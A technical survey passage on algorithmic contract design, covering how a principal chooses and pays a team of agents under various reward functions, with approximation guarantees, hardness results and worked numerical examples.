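$$\frac{c_i}{m_i} \;\le\; \frac{c_i}{p_i} \;=\; \frac{4p_i}{F} \;\le\; \frac{4m_i}{F},$$

where $p_i$ is his price. Adding up over a team $U$, the total share is at most $4f(U)/F$. This limit is useless for a team with a reward of $F/2$, because it allows shares of twice the reward. But removing a member never lowers the marginal contributions of the others, so the limit also holds for every smaller team the principal reaches by removing members. Once the reward has fallen to $F/8$, the shares add up to at most one half, and she keeps at least $F/16$. If some agent is so productive that removing him would skip past this point, hiring him alone is a good candidate.

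Suppose there are 100 identical agents with a cost of 0.0001 each, and a team of $k$ succeeds with probability $\sqrt k/10$. The best team has 25 members, succeeds half the time and earns the principal 0.376. With $F = 0.5$, each price is about 0.0035. The demand query returns all 100 agents, because even the hundredth adds 0.0050 to the success probability. This team would be certain to succeed, but each agent would need a 0.02 share of the reward, and the shares would add up to nearly twice the reward. Removing agents to bring the success probability down to about $F/8$, or 0.06, leaves one agent, who succeeds with probability 0.1. The principal then earns just under 0.1, about a quarter of the best payoff.

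Dütting and colleagues reduce the reward further, to about $F/32$, so that the argument also covers XOS rewards. They prove that the principal earns at least 1/258 of the best payoff. For submodular rewards, she can approximate the demand queries with value queries, using a known method, but the guarantee falls to 1/642.7 of the best payoff.

### From 258 to 3.287

In September 2026, Feldman and colleagues lowered the two factors to 3.287 and 6.128, plus an arbitrarily small error. They keep the square-root prices but also use the total share of the reward that the best team receives. An agent now counts as too expensive if he alone would need more than a set fraction of that total, rather than more than half of the reward. The principal doesn't know the total, but she can sort the agents by the share each would need alone and try every possible cutoff.

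The principal now sets each agent's price to $\sqrt{c_i x}$ and tries many values of $x$. For each value, she removes members from the team that the demand query returns until its reward is as close as possible to $x/2$. In the example with 100 agents, setting $x$ to 1 gives each agent a price of 0.01. The twenty-fifth agent adds 0.0101 and the twenty-sixth adds 0.0099, so the demand query returns the best team. Its reward is already $x/2$, so she removes nobody.

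A factor of 3.287 guarantees the principal at least 30% of the best payoff. No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor arbitrarily close to 1. Dütting and colleagues prove this by hiding a team $T$ that contains about a fifth of the agents. Every team of that size succeeds for certain, but each member of $T$ contributes slightly more to the team's success than a member of an ordinary team does, and so will work for a smaller share of the reward. The principal keeps about 79% of the reward if she hires $T$ and about 75% if she hires an ordinary team of the same size.

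To do much better than 0.75, she has to find a team that includes more than half of $T$. Only an exponentially small fraction of teams of that size do, and any other query reveals only that it did not find such a team. An algorithm therefore needs exponentially many value or demand queries to guarantee a factor below 1.03. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger had already ruled out a factor of 1.42 for value queries alone, unless P equals NP. The best possible factor for submodular rewards is thus between 1.03 and 3.287 with demand queries, and between 1.42 and 6.128 without them.

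### When agents need one another

The square-root method fails when agents complement each other. Suppose two agents each have a cost of 0.08, and the project succeeds with probability 0.1 if one works and 0.4 if both do. An agent working alone needs a share of 0.8, so the principal sets both aside in the second step and earns only 0.02 by hiring one of them. If she hires both, each adds 0.3 to the probability of success and needs a share of only about 0.27, so she earns about 0.187.

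Every part of the argument fails in this example. An agent needs a smaller share in the team than when working alone. The marginal contributions add up to 0.6, more than the reward of 0.4. Removing one agent makes the other more expensive.

Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues proved in *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* that no fast algorithm guarantees a constant fraction of the best payoff for supermodular rewards in general unless P equals NP, even with demand queries. They also ruled out an algorithm that comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. With a single agent, by contrast, the best share is easy to find when rewards are supermodular.

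If a project's reward is proportional to the number of pairs of members who work well together, each member's marginal contribution is proportional to his number of partners in the team. The principal then needs a team in which everyone has many partners. This could be where the difficulty comes from, since finding the best-connected group of a given size in a network is NP-hard.

XOS rewards allow a milder form of complementarity. Marginal contributions still add up to at most the reward, but removing one member can lower what another adds, as in the earlier example of scheduled meetings. Dütting and colleagues deal with this by having the principal remove, at each step, the member whose marginal contribution has shrunk most compared with what he added at the start. They prove that, near the target reward, she passes through a team in which everyone still adds at least half of his original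 amount. The factor of 258 therefore holds for XOS rewards too, but the principal needs demand queries. Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger showed that no algorithm using only value queries can guarantee a factor better than the order of $n^{1/6}$.

With subadditive rewards, marginal contributions can add up to more than the reward. In the earlier example, where one or two actions give 0.3 and all three give 0.6, each action's marginal contribution to the full set is 0.3, for a total of 0.9. Hiring the best single agent still comes within a factor of $n$ of the optimum, but Dütting and colleagues proved that no algorithm with polynomially many value and demand queries can guarantee a factor better than the order of $\sqrt n$.

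The construction also shows that small changes in $f$ can greatly affect the problem. In an example with 10,000 agents, where rewards are amounts of money rather than probabilities, one hidden team of 5,001 earns the principal about 52, and no other team earns her more than about 3. Yet the reward function differs by less than 3% from a submodular one, for which she could guarantee a profit within a factor of 3.287 of the best possible. An ordinary team of 5,001 produces a reward of 104 and each member adds 1, so the shares they need add up to more than the whole reward. The hidden team produces 105, so each member adds 2 and needs only half as large a share. A principal who estimated $f$ to within 3% could not tell which team to hire.

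A principal with a single agent can handle ultra functions in polynomial time, but these functions are harder still for teams. Feldman and colleagues proved this with a construction that can be illustrated with four agents, each with a cost of 1/6. One agent succeeds with probability 1/12, two with probability 1/6, and three or four with probability 2/3. In a team of three, each member adds 1/2 to the probability of success and needs a 1/3 share of the reward, so the principal keeps nothing. The principal loses money with a smaller team, and in a team of four no member adds to the probability of success.

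Suppose that one pair, agents A and B, succeeds with probability 1/12 instead of 1/6. If agent C joins them, he adds 7/12 instead of 1/2 to that probability and needs only 2/7 of the reward. The principal keeps 2/63, or about 0.03. The only profitable teams consist of A, B and one more agent. With 50 agents, the construction hides one team of 25 among more than 100 trillion, and a query about any other team rules out only that team. No algorithm with polynomially many queries can guarantee more than an exponentially small fraction of the best payoff.

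### The landscape in September 2026

Gross substitutes rewards make a single agent's best share easy to find. *Combinatorial Contract Design* listed as an open question whether they also allow a PTAS for teams, and Feldman and colleagues answered it by studying subclasses.

A weighted matroid rank function gives each agent a weight and limits which agents can count together. The reward is the largest total weight of any permitted set of agents who work. In the partition case, agents are divided into separate groups, each with a limit on how many can count, such as two designers and three programmers. Other matroids have less regular limits. For example, if each agent lays a cable, the cables that count can't form a loop.

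In an OXS function, agents fill places, such as shifts. Each agent may be worth a different amount in each place, and the reward is the value of the best matching of agents to places.

| Reward function | Best guarantee in polynomial time | Proven limit | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | FPTAS | Exact optimum is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Partition matroid rank, weighted | FPTAS | Exact optimum is NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
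| General weighted matroid rank | EPTAS | No FPTAS | Number of queries |
| OXS (matching), and gross substitutes in general | Factor 3.287 | No PTAS | P ≠ NP |
| Submodular, value and demand queries | Factor 3.287 | No factor below 1.03 | Number of queries |
| Submodular, value queries only | Factor 6.128 | No factor of 1.42 | P ≠ NP |
| XOS, value and demand queries | Factor 258 | No factor below 1.03 | Number of queries |
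| XOS, value queries only | Factor $n$ | No factor better than order $n^{1/6}$ | Number of queries |
| Subadditive | Factor $n$ | No factor better than order $\sqrt n$ | Number of queries |
| Ultra | – | No factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in $n$ | Number of queries |
| Supermodular | – | No constant factor | P ≠ NP |

Matroid limits add little difficulty because the principal never gains by hiring agents beyond them. A surplus agent adds nothing and makes the others' work matter less. Within the limits, contributions add up, so each agent again needs a fixed share. In the partition case, the principal can use the rounding method while tracking how many agents she has hired from the current group.

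For general matroids, Feldman and colleagues fix a budget for the total share and use a known method to find the heaviest permitted group within it. About 100 budgets are enough for an error of 10%, because either one member of the best team alone earns the principal nearly as much as the whole team, or she keeps at least 1/31 of the reward. If no member supplies more than 29/30 of the reward, the second case holds. Removing a member saves the principal his share but loses the reward he supplies, and this can't raise her profit if the team is already the best. So his share is at most 30 times her own share multiplied by the fraction of the reward he supplies. Adding these bounds over all members shows that the team's share is at most 30 times hers.

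No FPTAS exists for general matroids, and the proof again uses the payoff $x(1-x)$. The principal earns 1/4 only if she finds a permitted group of the largest possible size whose weights add up to exactly a given total. With additive rewards, she could use the table of totals to search for an exact weight quickly when the numbers are small, but no algorithm can do this for a general matroid with polynomially many queries. An FPTAS would be precise enough in these cases to distinguish 1/4 from the next best payoff, so it would find such a group with polynomially many queries, which is impossible.

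OXS rewards are harder because the other agents can be reassigned when one shirks. Suppose agent D produces 3 on the evening shift, while agent U produces 2 on that shift or 1 in the morning. Together they produce 4. If D shirks, U moves to the evening and produces 2, so D's marginal contribution is 2 instead of 3, and he needs a 50% larger share.

Feldman and colleagues use this effect to encode the problem of splitting a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For each point, the principal hires one of two agents, and the choice determines the point's group. Each link has two agents like D. If the link's ends are in the same group, both agents have a stand-in like U. If the ends are in different groups, one of the two has no stand-in and accepts a smaller share. The cheapest team therefore corresponds to the split with the most links between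 groups, and that problem has no PTAS unless P equals NP.

The proof rules out only fast algorithms with very small errors. To find a split within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best one, the principal would need a team within $\varepsilon/2400$ of the best payoff. A fast algorithm with a factor of 1.001 would not contradict the proof, so the best factor a fast algorithm can achieve for gross substitutes could be far below 3.287.

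Some of the positive results still hold under extra constraints. *Combinatorial Contract Design* reports constant-factor approximation algorithms for a principal with a limited budget for pay or a limit on team size, and for one who must divide agents among several projects. If she has to pay every member the same, her best payoff can fall by a factor of order $\ln n/\ln\ln n$, but with submodular rewards she can still find a team within a constant factor of the best one under equal pay. Dütting and colleagues note that she can sometimes gain by having agents randomize between working and shirking. For submodular and XOS rewards, later work bounds this gain by a constant factor.

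### When the principal sees each agent's result

Much of the difficulty comes from basing everyone's pay on one shared result. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies a principal who sees each agent's own result, as a firm sees how much each salesperson sells. Each result depends only on that agent's action, so the principal can pay each agent for his own result alone, and nobody can free ride.

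For each agent and each of his actions, the principal finds the cheapest payments that induce the action, using the linear program for a single agent. Let $P_i(a_i)$ be the expected payment that gets agent $i$ to take action $a_i$, and let $R(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be the expected reward from all the results together. She earns

$$R(a_1, \dots, a_n) - \sum_i P_i(a_i).$$

If the reward is a sum of separate amounts, one for each agent, this expression is also a sum, so she can choose the best action for each agent without considering the others.

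Suppose the three agents with contributions of 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15 each have a deal of their own, worth 1 to the principal. Agent $i$ closes his deal with probability equal to his contribution $v_i$ if he works and never if he shirks, and his cost is still $v_i^2$. The principal offers him a share $v_i$ of the deal, which just covers his cost, and she keeps $v_i(1-v_i)$. She hires all three and earns $142/225$, or about 0.631, instead of 0.249. She has no partition problem to solve, because each agent's share now applies only to his own deal.

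The problem becomes hard again when the agents' results interact. Castiglioni and colleagues first consider increasing returns, where an extra unit from one agent is worth more when the results are already high. In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best payoff unless P equals NP, even if the numbers of actions and outcomes per agent are fixed. The same holds for choosing the best combination of actions when the principal pays nothing and the agents are indifferent. The difficulty therefore comes from finding a good combination of actions, not from incentives. It also makes it unreasonable to assume, as is usual, that indifferent agents choose what the principal prefers, since they could not be expected to find that combination. The contract therefore has to recommend an action to each agent.

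The problem becomes easy if costlier actions make high results more likely, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. The principal can then rank each agent's actions by cost. Moving one agent to a costlier action increases her gain from moving another, and the payment each agent needs does not depend on the others. Her payoff is therefore supermodular in the agents' positions in their rankings, and a computer can maximize it exactly in polynomial time. When the agents share one result, supermodular rewards do not help in this way, because the share each agent needs changes with the team.

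The limits are stricter with diminishing returns. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor much below $n$ unless P equals NP. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of them neighbours, which they had also used for agents of many types. A constant factor is possible when the agents share one result because sharing rules out many of the difficult cases. Paying many agents out of one result is profitable only if the square roots of their costs have a small sum. With separate results, the principal may profit from agents whose combined cost uses up almost the whole reward, and a small mistake in choosing them wipes out her profit.

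Castiglioni and colleagues also give an algorithm with a weaker kind of guarantee. If the best contract yields an expected reward $R$ for an expected payment $P$, the algorithm finds a contract that earns the principal at least

$$\left(1 - \frac1e\right)R - P,$$

minus a small error, with high probability. If $R$ is 0.8 and $P$ is 0.2, the best payoff is 0.6 and she can count on about 0.31. If $P$ is 0.6, the best payoff is 0.2 and the guarantee is negative, so it promises her nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only when pay takes up a modest part of the reward.

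Almost the same guarantees hold when agents have private costs and abilities. The principal asks each agent to report his cost and ability, then draws the contracts at random from a distribution that depends on the reports. She chooses these distributions so that no agent gains by misreporting, whatever the others report.

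## Two agents with several actions each, 2025 to 2026

The proofs that choosing a team is computationally hard all use large teams. When each person can only work or shirk, a principal with ten candidates has 1,024 possible teams, and a computer can quickly check them all. In October 2025, *Combinatorial Contract Design* still listed as an open question how well a principal can do with only a few agents.

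A contract for two agents can be hard to compute only if at least one of them has a very large number of actions. Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) observed in *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions* that Grossman and Hart's method still works for a team if the input lists every combination of the agents' actions. The method solves one linear program for each combination. This becomes impractical when each agent can choose any set of tasks, because two agents with 25 tasks each have $2^{50}$ combinations.

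### When one agent's choice depends on another's

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, let each agent $i$ choose any set of actions $S_i$ from his own list. The project succeeds with probability $f(S)$, where $S$ is the set of all actions taken. Agent $i$ receives a share $\alpha_i$ of the reward and nets $\alpha_i f(S) - c(S_i)$, and the principal keeps $(1-\sum_i\alpha_i)f(S)$. Every contract has at least one equilibrium, by the argument Dai and Toikka used for teams. Any set that maximizes $f(S) - \sum_i c(S_i)/\alpha_i$ is an equilibrium, so a single demand query finds one.

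An example from the paper shows what changes when an agent has more than one action. Agent 1 can take action 1, at cost 0.1, and action 2, at cost 0.24. Agent 2 can take only action 3, at a tiny cost, say 0.01. The rewards are submodular.

| Actions taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 7/16 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 9/16 | 1 | 1 |

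The principal does best with actions 2 and 3. If agent 2 works, switching from action 1 to action 2 raises the chance of success by 7/16 and costs agent 1 an extra 0.14, so he needs a share of at least 0.32 to switch. Agent 2 needs a share of 0.04, which leaves the principal 0.64. If agent 2 stops working, the same switch raises the chance of success by only 5/16. Agent 1 would then need a share of 0.448, so at 0.32 he goes back to action 1.

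Work-or-shirk teams with submodular rewards never behave this way, a property that the algorithms for hiring a team relied on when they removed members.

Dütting and colleagues replaced it with a weaker property. They call a set $S$ subset stable under a contract if no agent gains by dropping some of his actions, even if he might gain by adding or exchanging some. Suppose the principal doubles every share and adds a tiny amount to each, and let $S'$ be any equilibrium of the new contract. Consider the actions that agent $i$ takes in $S$ but not in $S'$.

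- He does not want to drop them from $S$, so they cost at most $\alpha_i$ times what they contribute there.
- He does not want to add them to $S'$, so they cost at least $2\alpha_i$ times what they would add there.

They would therefore add at most half as much to $S'$ as they contribute to $S$. With submodular rewards, the contributions of different agents to $S$ total at most $f(S)$, so adding all the missing actions to $S'$ would raise the reward by at most $f(S)/2$. So the reward of $S'$ is at least $f(S)/2$.

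The principal now needs only a subset-stable set with a high reward and a total share of at most one quarter, since doubling the shares leaves her about half of the reward. She can use square-root prices to find one, as when hiring a team, except that each agent's price depends on the square root of the total cost of his actions. If a single agent supplies much of the best reward, a contract for him alone is good enough. Together these steps guarantee her a constant fraction of the best payoff for submodular rewards, using value and demand queries, whichever equilibrium the agents play.

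### From critical values to critical contracts

In November 2026, Ezra and colleagues asked what prevents the principal from finding the exact optimum, or getting very close to it, when the team is small. They extended the one-agent method, which lists the critical values and compares what the principal earns at each one.

With the other agents' actions fixed, agent $i$ keeps to his own actions when his share lies in an interval that does not depend on the other agents' shares. With two agents, the contracts that keep a given set of actions in equilibrium therefore form a rectangle. The critical contract for that set is the rectangle's lower left corner, where both shares are smallest. In the example, agent 1 takes only action 1 and agent 2 shirks if agent 1's share is between 0.229 and 0.448 and agent 2's is at most 0.08, so the critical contract pays shares of 0.229 and 0. The best contract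 is always critical, because any other contract that sustains the same actions pays the agents more.

| Step | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the number of candidates | The agent's best responses form a list ordered by reward | The corners lie in a plane and may be far more numerous |
| Find the candidates | Shares are numbers on a line, so the search can split the line | One contract may pay agent 1 more and another pay agent 2 more, so there is no single order |
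| Find what a candidate earns | A demand query gives the best response | A contract may have several equilibria, and a demand query may not return the best |

The contract with shares of 0.32 and 0.04 illustrates the last row. Actions 2 and 3 together are an equilibrium, but so is action 1 alone. Agent 2 would add only 1/8 to action 1, and a 0.04 share of that does not cover his cost. In the equilibrium with action 1 alone, the principal keeps 0.28 instead of 0.64.

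For each step, Ezra and colleagues found a class of rewards for which that step alone causes the difficulty, even with two agents.

| Reward function | Number of critical contracts | Finding them | Choosing the best equilibrium | Best contract for a small team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted matroid rank | Polynomial | Easy | Easy | Polynomial time |
| Weighted matroid rank | Polynomial | Easy | No PTAS | Constant factor, no PTAS |
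| Some gross substitutes | Polynomial | Exponentially many queries | Easy | Constant factor, no PTAS |
| Supermodular | More than polynomial | Easy if there are few | Easy | No finite factor |

The entries for supermodular and weighted matroid rank rewards assume that P ≠ NP. The bound for gross substitutes is on the number of queries, so it does not need this assumption.

### Supermodular rewards: too many candidates

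A single agent with supermodular rewards only adds actions as his share rises, so he has at most as many critical values as actions. With two agents, finding the best equilibrium is still easy. Each agent's work makes the other's more valuable, so one equilibrium contains all the others. A computer can find it by starting with every action and letting each agent drop the actions he does not want, given what the other still does. Each round removes at least one action, so the process soon stops.

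If one agent's share rises and the other's stays fixed, this largest equilibrium only grows. But if agent 1's share rises by as much as agent 2's falls, agent 1 takes on actions while agent 2 gives some up. Ezra and colleagues constructed problems in which shifting the share between agents in this way, with the total fixed, produces exponentially many different sets of actions.

Their construction represents every subset of $k$ items by an interval on a line, where the position $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 as agent 1's share rises. For each item, agent 1 has an "include" action and agent 2 an "exclude" action. Agent 2 excludes item 1 in the left third of the line, agent 1 includes it in the right third, and neither acts in the middle. Each outer third splits into thirds again for item 2, and so on. At $\tau = 0.7$, for example, agent 1 includes item 1, and agent 2 excludes item 2 because 0.7 lies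 in the left third of the interval from 2/3 to 1. The $k$ items give $2^k$ separate intervals.

The choice on item 1 has to influence the choice on item 2, but not the reverse, although the agents share one reward. The reward comes from a network in which each link pays its weight if the agents take both actions it joins. A chain of three links, with weights 0.01, 0.1 and 1, can connect an earlier action to a later one through two intermediate actions, one for each agent. Suppose each intermediate action costs 0.49 times the total weight of its two links. If the earlier action is taken, a share of 0.49 for each agent covers these costs. If it is not, the chain loses only 0.01, but one agent now needs a share of 0.539 while the other still needs 0.49, which adds up to more than the whole reward. The link of weight 1 therefore adds to the reward from the later action only if the earlier one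 is taken, while the chain adds almost nothing to the reward from the earlier action.

Two further actions test whether the items in a subset add up to a target. Let $d$ be the difference between their sum and the target. One test action adds $b+d$ to the reward and the other adds $b-d$, and each costs $c$. For both to be worthwhile, the total share must be at least

$$\frac{c}{b+d} + \frac{c}{b-d} = \frac{2cb}{b^2-d^2},$$

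which is smallest when $d = 0$. With $b = 15$ and $c = 7.49$, the two agents need 0.9987 of the reward if the sum is exactly right and 1.003 if it is off by one. No affordable contract can therefore sustain both tests for a wrong sum.

A successful test makes a very valuable pair of actions worthwhile. One last action is so expensive that only the value of this pair can cover its cost, and the project earns nothing without that action. So the principal can make a positive profit if and only if the Subset Sum instance has a solution. An algorithm with any finite approximation factor would have to distinguish a positive profit from zero, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

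Ezra and colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds the exact optimum for any number of agents in time polynomial in the number of critical contracts, so that number is the only obstacle to computing the optimum efficiently. The algorithm repeatedly looks for the cheapest contract whose largest equilibrium earns more than the best reward found so far.

In the hard cases, all $2^k$ stretches lie within a band of shares narrower than $10^{-20}$, and no real contract could distinguish shares that close together. For a fixed number of agents, trying a grid of contracts finds a profit that falls short of the best by at most any chosen fraction of the largest possible reward, in time polynomial in the input and in one over that fraction. The profit that is hard to find must therefore be negligible compared with that reward.

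### Gross substitutes: one good contract among few

With gross substitutes, the principal may be unable to find the best contract even when there are few critical contracts. In the construction by Ezra and colleagues, agent 1 has one valuable action, V, and $2k$ ordinary ones. Agent 2 has two actions, X and Y. V costs agent 1 $2k^2$. It adds $6k^2$ to the reward if agent 2 does not take Y, but only about $4k^2$ if he does. At a share of 1/3, agent 1 therefore takes V only if agent 2 does not take Y.

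The principal wants agent 1 to take V and agent 2 to take X alone. Agent 2's share must be high enough that he prefers X to the cheaper Y, but low enough that he does not take both. For almost every choice of ordinary actions by agent 1, no share meets both conditions. For one hidden set of $k$ ordinary actions, exactly one share does. If agent 2 receives slightly less, he switches to Y, and if he receives slightly more, he takes both X and Y, and in both cases agent 1 drops V.

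Every other contract earns the principal less than 63/64 of the best payoff. The right share for agent 2 differs for each possible hidden set, so the principal has to identify the set. With $k = 32$, the agents have 67 actions between them and there are about $9\times10^{17}$ possible sets. One value query can rule out at most 33 of them, and asking for all the best equilibria under a given contract rules out at most one. An algorithm that succeeds two thirds of the time therefore needs at least 18 quadrillion queries. The number of critical contracts grows only in proportion to the number of actions, since the agents' incentives depend mainly on how many ordinary actions agent 1 takes and whether they include the hidden set.

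With one agent, a principal who is unsure of a critical value can safely pay slightly too much. In this construction, she loses at least 1/64 of her payoff if she overpays agent 2 by any amount. The assumption that ties go to the principal also matters much more than with one agent, where it is harmless. No raise can turn the tie into a strict preference here, so the proof covers only a principal who relies on ties going her way.

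### Weighted matroid rank: many equilibria under one contract

If rewards are a weighted matroid rank function, with a weight for each action instead of each agent, the principal can write down a list that contains every critical contract. When an agent drops an action, the reward falls by that action's weight minus the weight of any action that replaces it. The smallest share that keeps the agent from dropping it is therefore a difference in cost divided by a difference in weight. With $m$ actions, there are on the order of $m^2$ possible shares for each agent and $m^4$ pairs for two agents.

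The hard part is finding the best equilibrium under a known contract. Ezra and colleagues start from the problem of colouring items red or blue so that as many of the given groups of three as possible contain both colours. The two agents lay red and blue cables, and cables that form a loop again cannot all count. Each agent has one isolated cable so valuable and so expensive that the best contract must give him a share of exactly 1/4.

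For every item, each agent can lay a cable between the same two points, with a weight of 32 and a cost of 6. At a share of 1/4, an agent who has laid the cable nets 2 and so keeps it, and the other agent gains nothing by laying a second. Every colouring of the items therefore corresponds to an equilibrium, where an item's colour shows which agent laid its cable. Further cables earn 48 for each group with both colours and at most 40 for each group with only one. An equilibrium with the highest reward therefore gives the best colouring, and finding the best colouring has no PTAS unless P equals NP.

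This proof rules out only very precise algorithms. It is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some colouring mixes every group from cases where no colouring mixes many more than 19 in 20. But leaving one group in 20 unmixed reduces the principal's payoff by less than 0.02%.

If all the weights are equal, the principal can find the best contract in polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed. Each action that counts adds one unit, so an agent takes it only if its cost is at most his share. For each contract on the list, the principal discards the actions that cost more than their agent's share and builds the largest permitted set from the rest, adding the lowest-cost actions first. This set is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher reward. If the number of agents is not fixed, the problem has no PTAS unless P equals NP. Choosing the best equilibrium is also easy with unequal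 weights if the actions fall into separate groups, each with a limit on how many can count.

### Subadditive rewards: a factor of order √n

For subadditive rewards with $n$ agents, earlier work left a gap between an approximation guarantee of order $n$ and a lower bound of order $\sqrt n$. Ezra and colleagues closed the gap with an algorithm that achieves a factor of order $\sqrt n$ for teams of any size.

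The principal tries contracts that each pay only one agent. She also divides the agents arbitrarily into about $\sqrt n$ blocks of about $\sqrt n$ agents, and for each block tries a contract that pays every member $1/(4\sqrt n)$ of the reward and everyone else nothing. With 100 agents, she tries ten blocks of ten and pays each member 2.5%. She uses a demand query to find an equilibrium for each block, then keeps the best of all the contracts she tried.

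To see why this works, suppose that no agent's share exceeds one half in the best contract, and let $S$ be its equilibrium. If some agent's actions alone would produce a sizeable part of $f(S)/\sqrt n$, a contract for him alone is good enough. Otherwise the reward $f(S_i)$ from each agent's actions alone is small. Agent $i$ could do nothing, so with subadditive rewards his cost is at most $\alpha_i f(S_i)$. The shares add up to at most 1, so the total cost is at most the largest $f(S_i)$, which is small enough for low shares to suffice.

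With 100 agents, if no $f(S_i)$ exceeds $f(S)/320$, the total cost is also at most $f(S)/320$. At a share of 1/40, an equilibrium can maximize the reward minus 40 times the cost. Over all ten blocks, 40 times the cost is at most $f(S)/8$, and the blocks' separate rewards add up to at least $f(S)$, so for some block the difference is at least a tenth of $\tfrac78 f(S)$. The demand query finds an equilibrium whose reward is at least that large, and the principal keeps three quarters of it, or at least 6.5% of $f(S)$. A separate argument covers an agent whose share exceeds one half.

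The result settles how the factor grows with team size, but the proven constant is large. The general guarantee is $1/(8000\sqrt n)$ of the best payoff. In a work-or-shirk team, hiring only the best agent guarantees $1/n$ of the best payoff, which is better unless the team has more than 64 million members. Every contract the algorithm tries pays all its recipients the same share, so the result shows that equal pay reduces the principal's payoff by at most a factor of order $\sqrt n$. Earlier work shows that the loss can be that large.

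### A limit on total pay

A startup may have to reserve part of its equity for investors, leaving less for its engineers. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (*One Action Too Many*, 2025) studied a principal who may pay out at most a fraction $B$ of the reward. For submodular rewards and any $B$ strictly between 0 and 1, they proved that no algorithm with polynomially many value and demand queries can guarantee any finite approximation factor.

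The example with three actions shows the cause on a small scale. Suppose the principal may pay out at most 0.4. Action 2 alone requires a share of 0.448, which exceeds the limit, but actions 2 and 3 together require only 0.36. She can therefore afford action 2 only if she also hires the agent who takes action 3, which makes action 2 more attractive.

In the proof, every agent but one either works or shirks, and the remaining agent can also choose between a good action and a bad one. Without the good action, the reward is negligible. The principal can induce it within her budget only if one particular half of the other agents work and the rest shirk. There are exponentially many possible halves, so a short series of queries cannot find the right one. The construction fails without a budget limit, because the good equilibrium uses up the whole budget and leaves the principal only about $(1-B)/2$,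 which shrinks to zero as $B$ approaches 1.

Feldman and colleagues showed that this impossibility requires submodular rewards, a budget and an agent with an extra action together. With any two of these, a constant factor is still possible. If rewards satisfy gross substitutes, an agent never does less because others do less. To him, an action that someone else takes is like an item with a price of zero, and the price becomes prohibitive if the other agent drops the action. Under gross substitutes, raising the price of one item never makes a buyer drop another. This restores the property that the hiring algorithms use, so the principal can get a constant factor under any budget with only value queries. The same holds if she wants to maximize the chance of success or total welfare instead of her profit. For additive rewards there is an FPTAS, the first for teams whose members have several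 actions.

### Which equilibrium the agents play

Except for the guarantee of Dütting and colleagues for submodular rewards, these results assume that the agents play the equilibrium the principal recommends. In the three-action example, the principal can avoid the bad equilibrium at little cost. If she pays agent 2 slightly more than 0.08, he works whatever agent 1 does. If she also pays agent 1 slightly more than 0.32, she keeps about 0.60 instead of 0.64. For XOS rewards, however, Dütting and colleagues found cases in which every contract has some bad equilibrium. With weighted matroid rank rewards, finding the best equilibrium is hard, so the principal may not know which one to recommend, and she cannot expect the agents to reach it on their own.

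The results also assume pure equilibria, in which no agent randomizes. According to *Combinatorial Contract Design*, the gain from randomizing under submodular and XOS rewards is still at most a constant factor when agents have several actions and coordinate their choices. For subadditive rewards, Ezra and colleagues proved that the gain is at most of order $\sqrt n$, which matches known examples.

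The results are different when rewards are supermodular and each agent has several actions. If a mediator privately tells each agent what to do and nobody gains by disobeying, the principal earns no more than in a pure equilibrium. But she can earn arbitrarily more if each agent must decide whether to obey before hearing his instructions.

Cacciamani and colleagues let the principal vary the payments along with her private recommendations. These contracts can also earn her arbitrarily more than the best fixed contract, and an algorithm can approximate the best of them as closely as desired in polynomial time if the input lists every combination of actions. They add that some agents may refuse to take part because the contracts are complicated to carry out and require highly rational agents.
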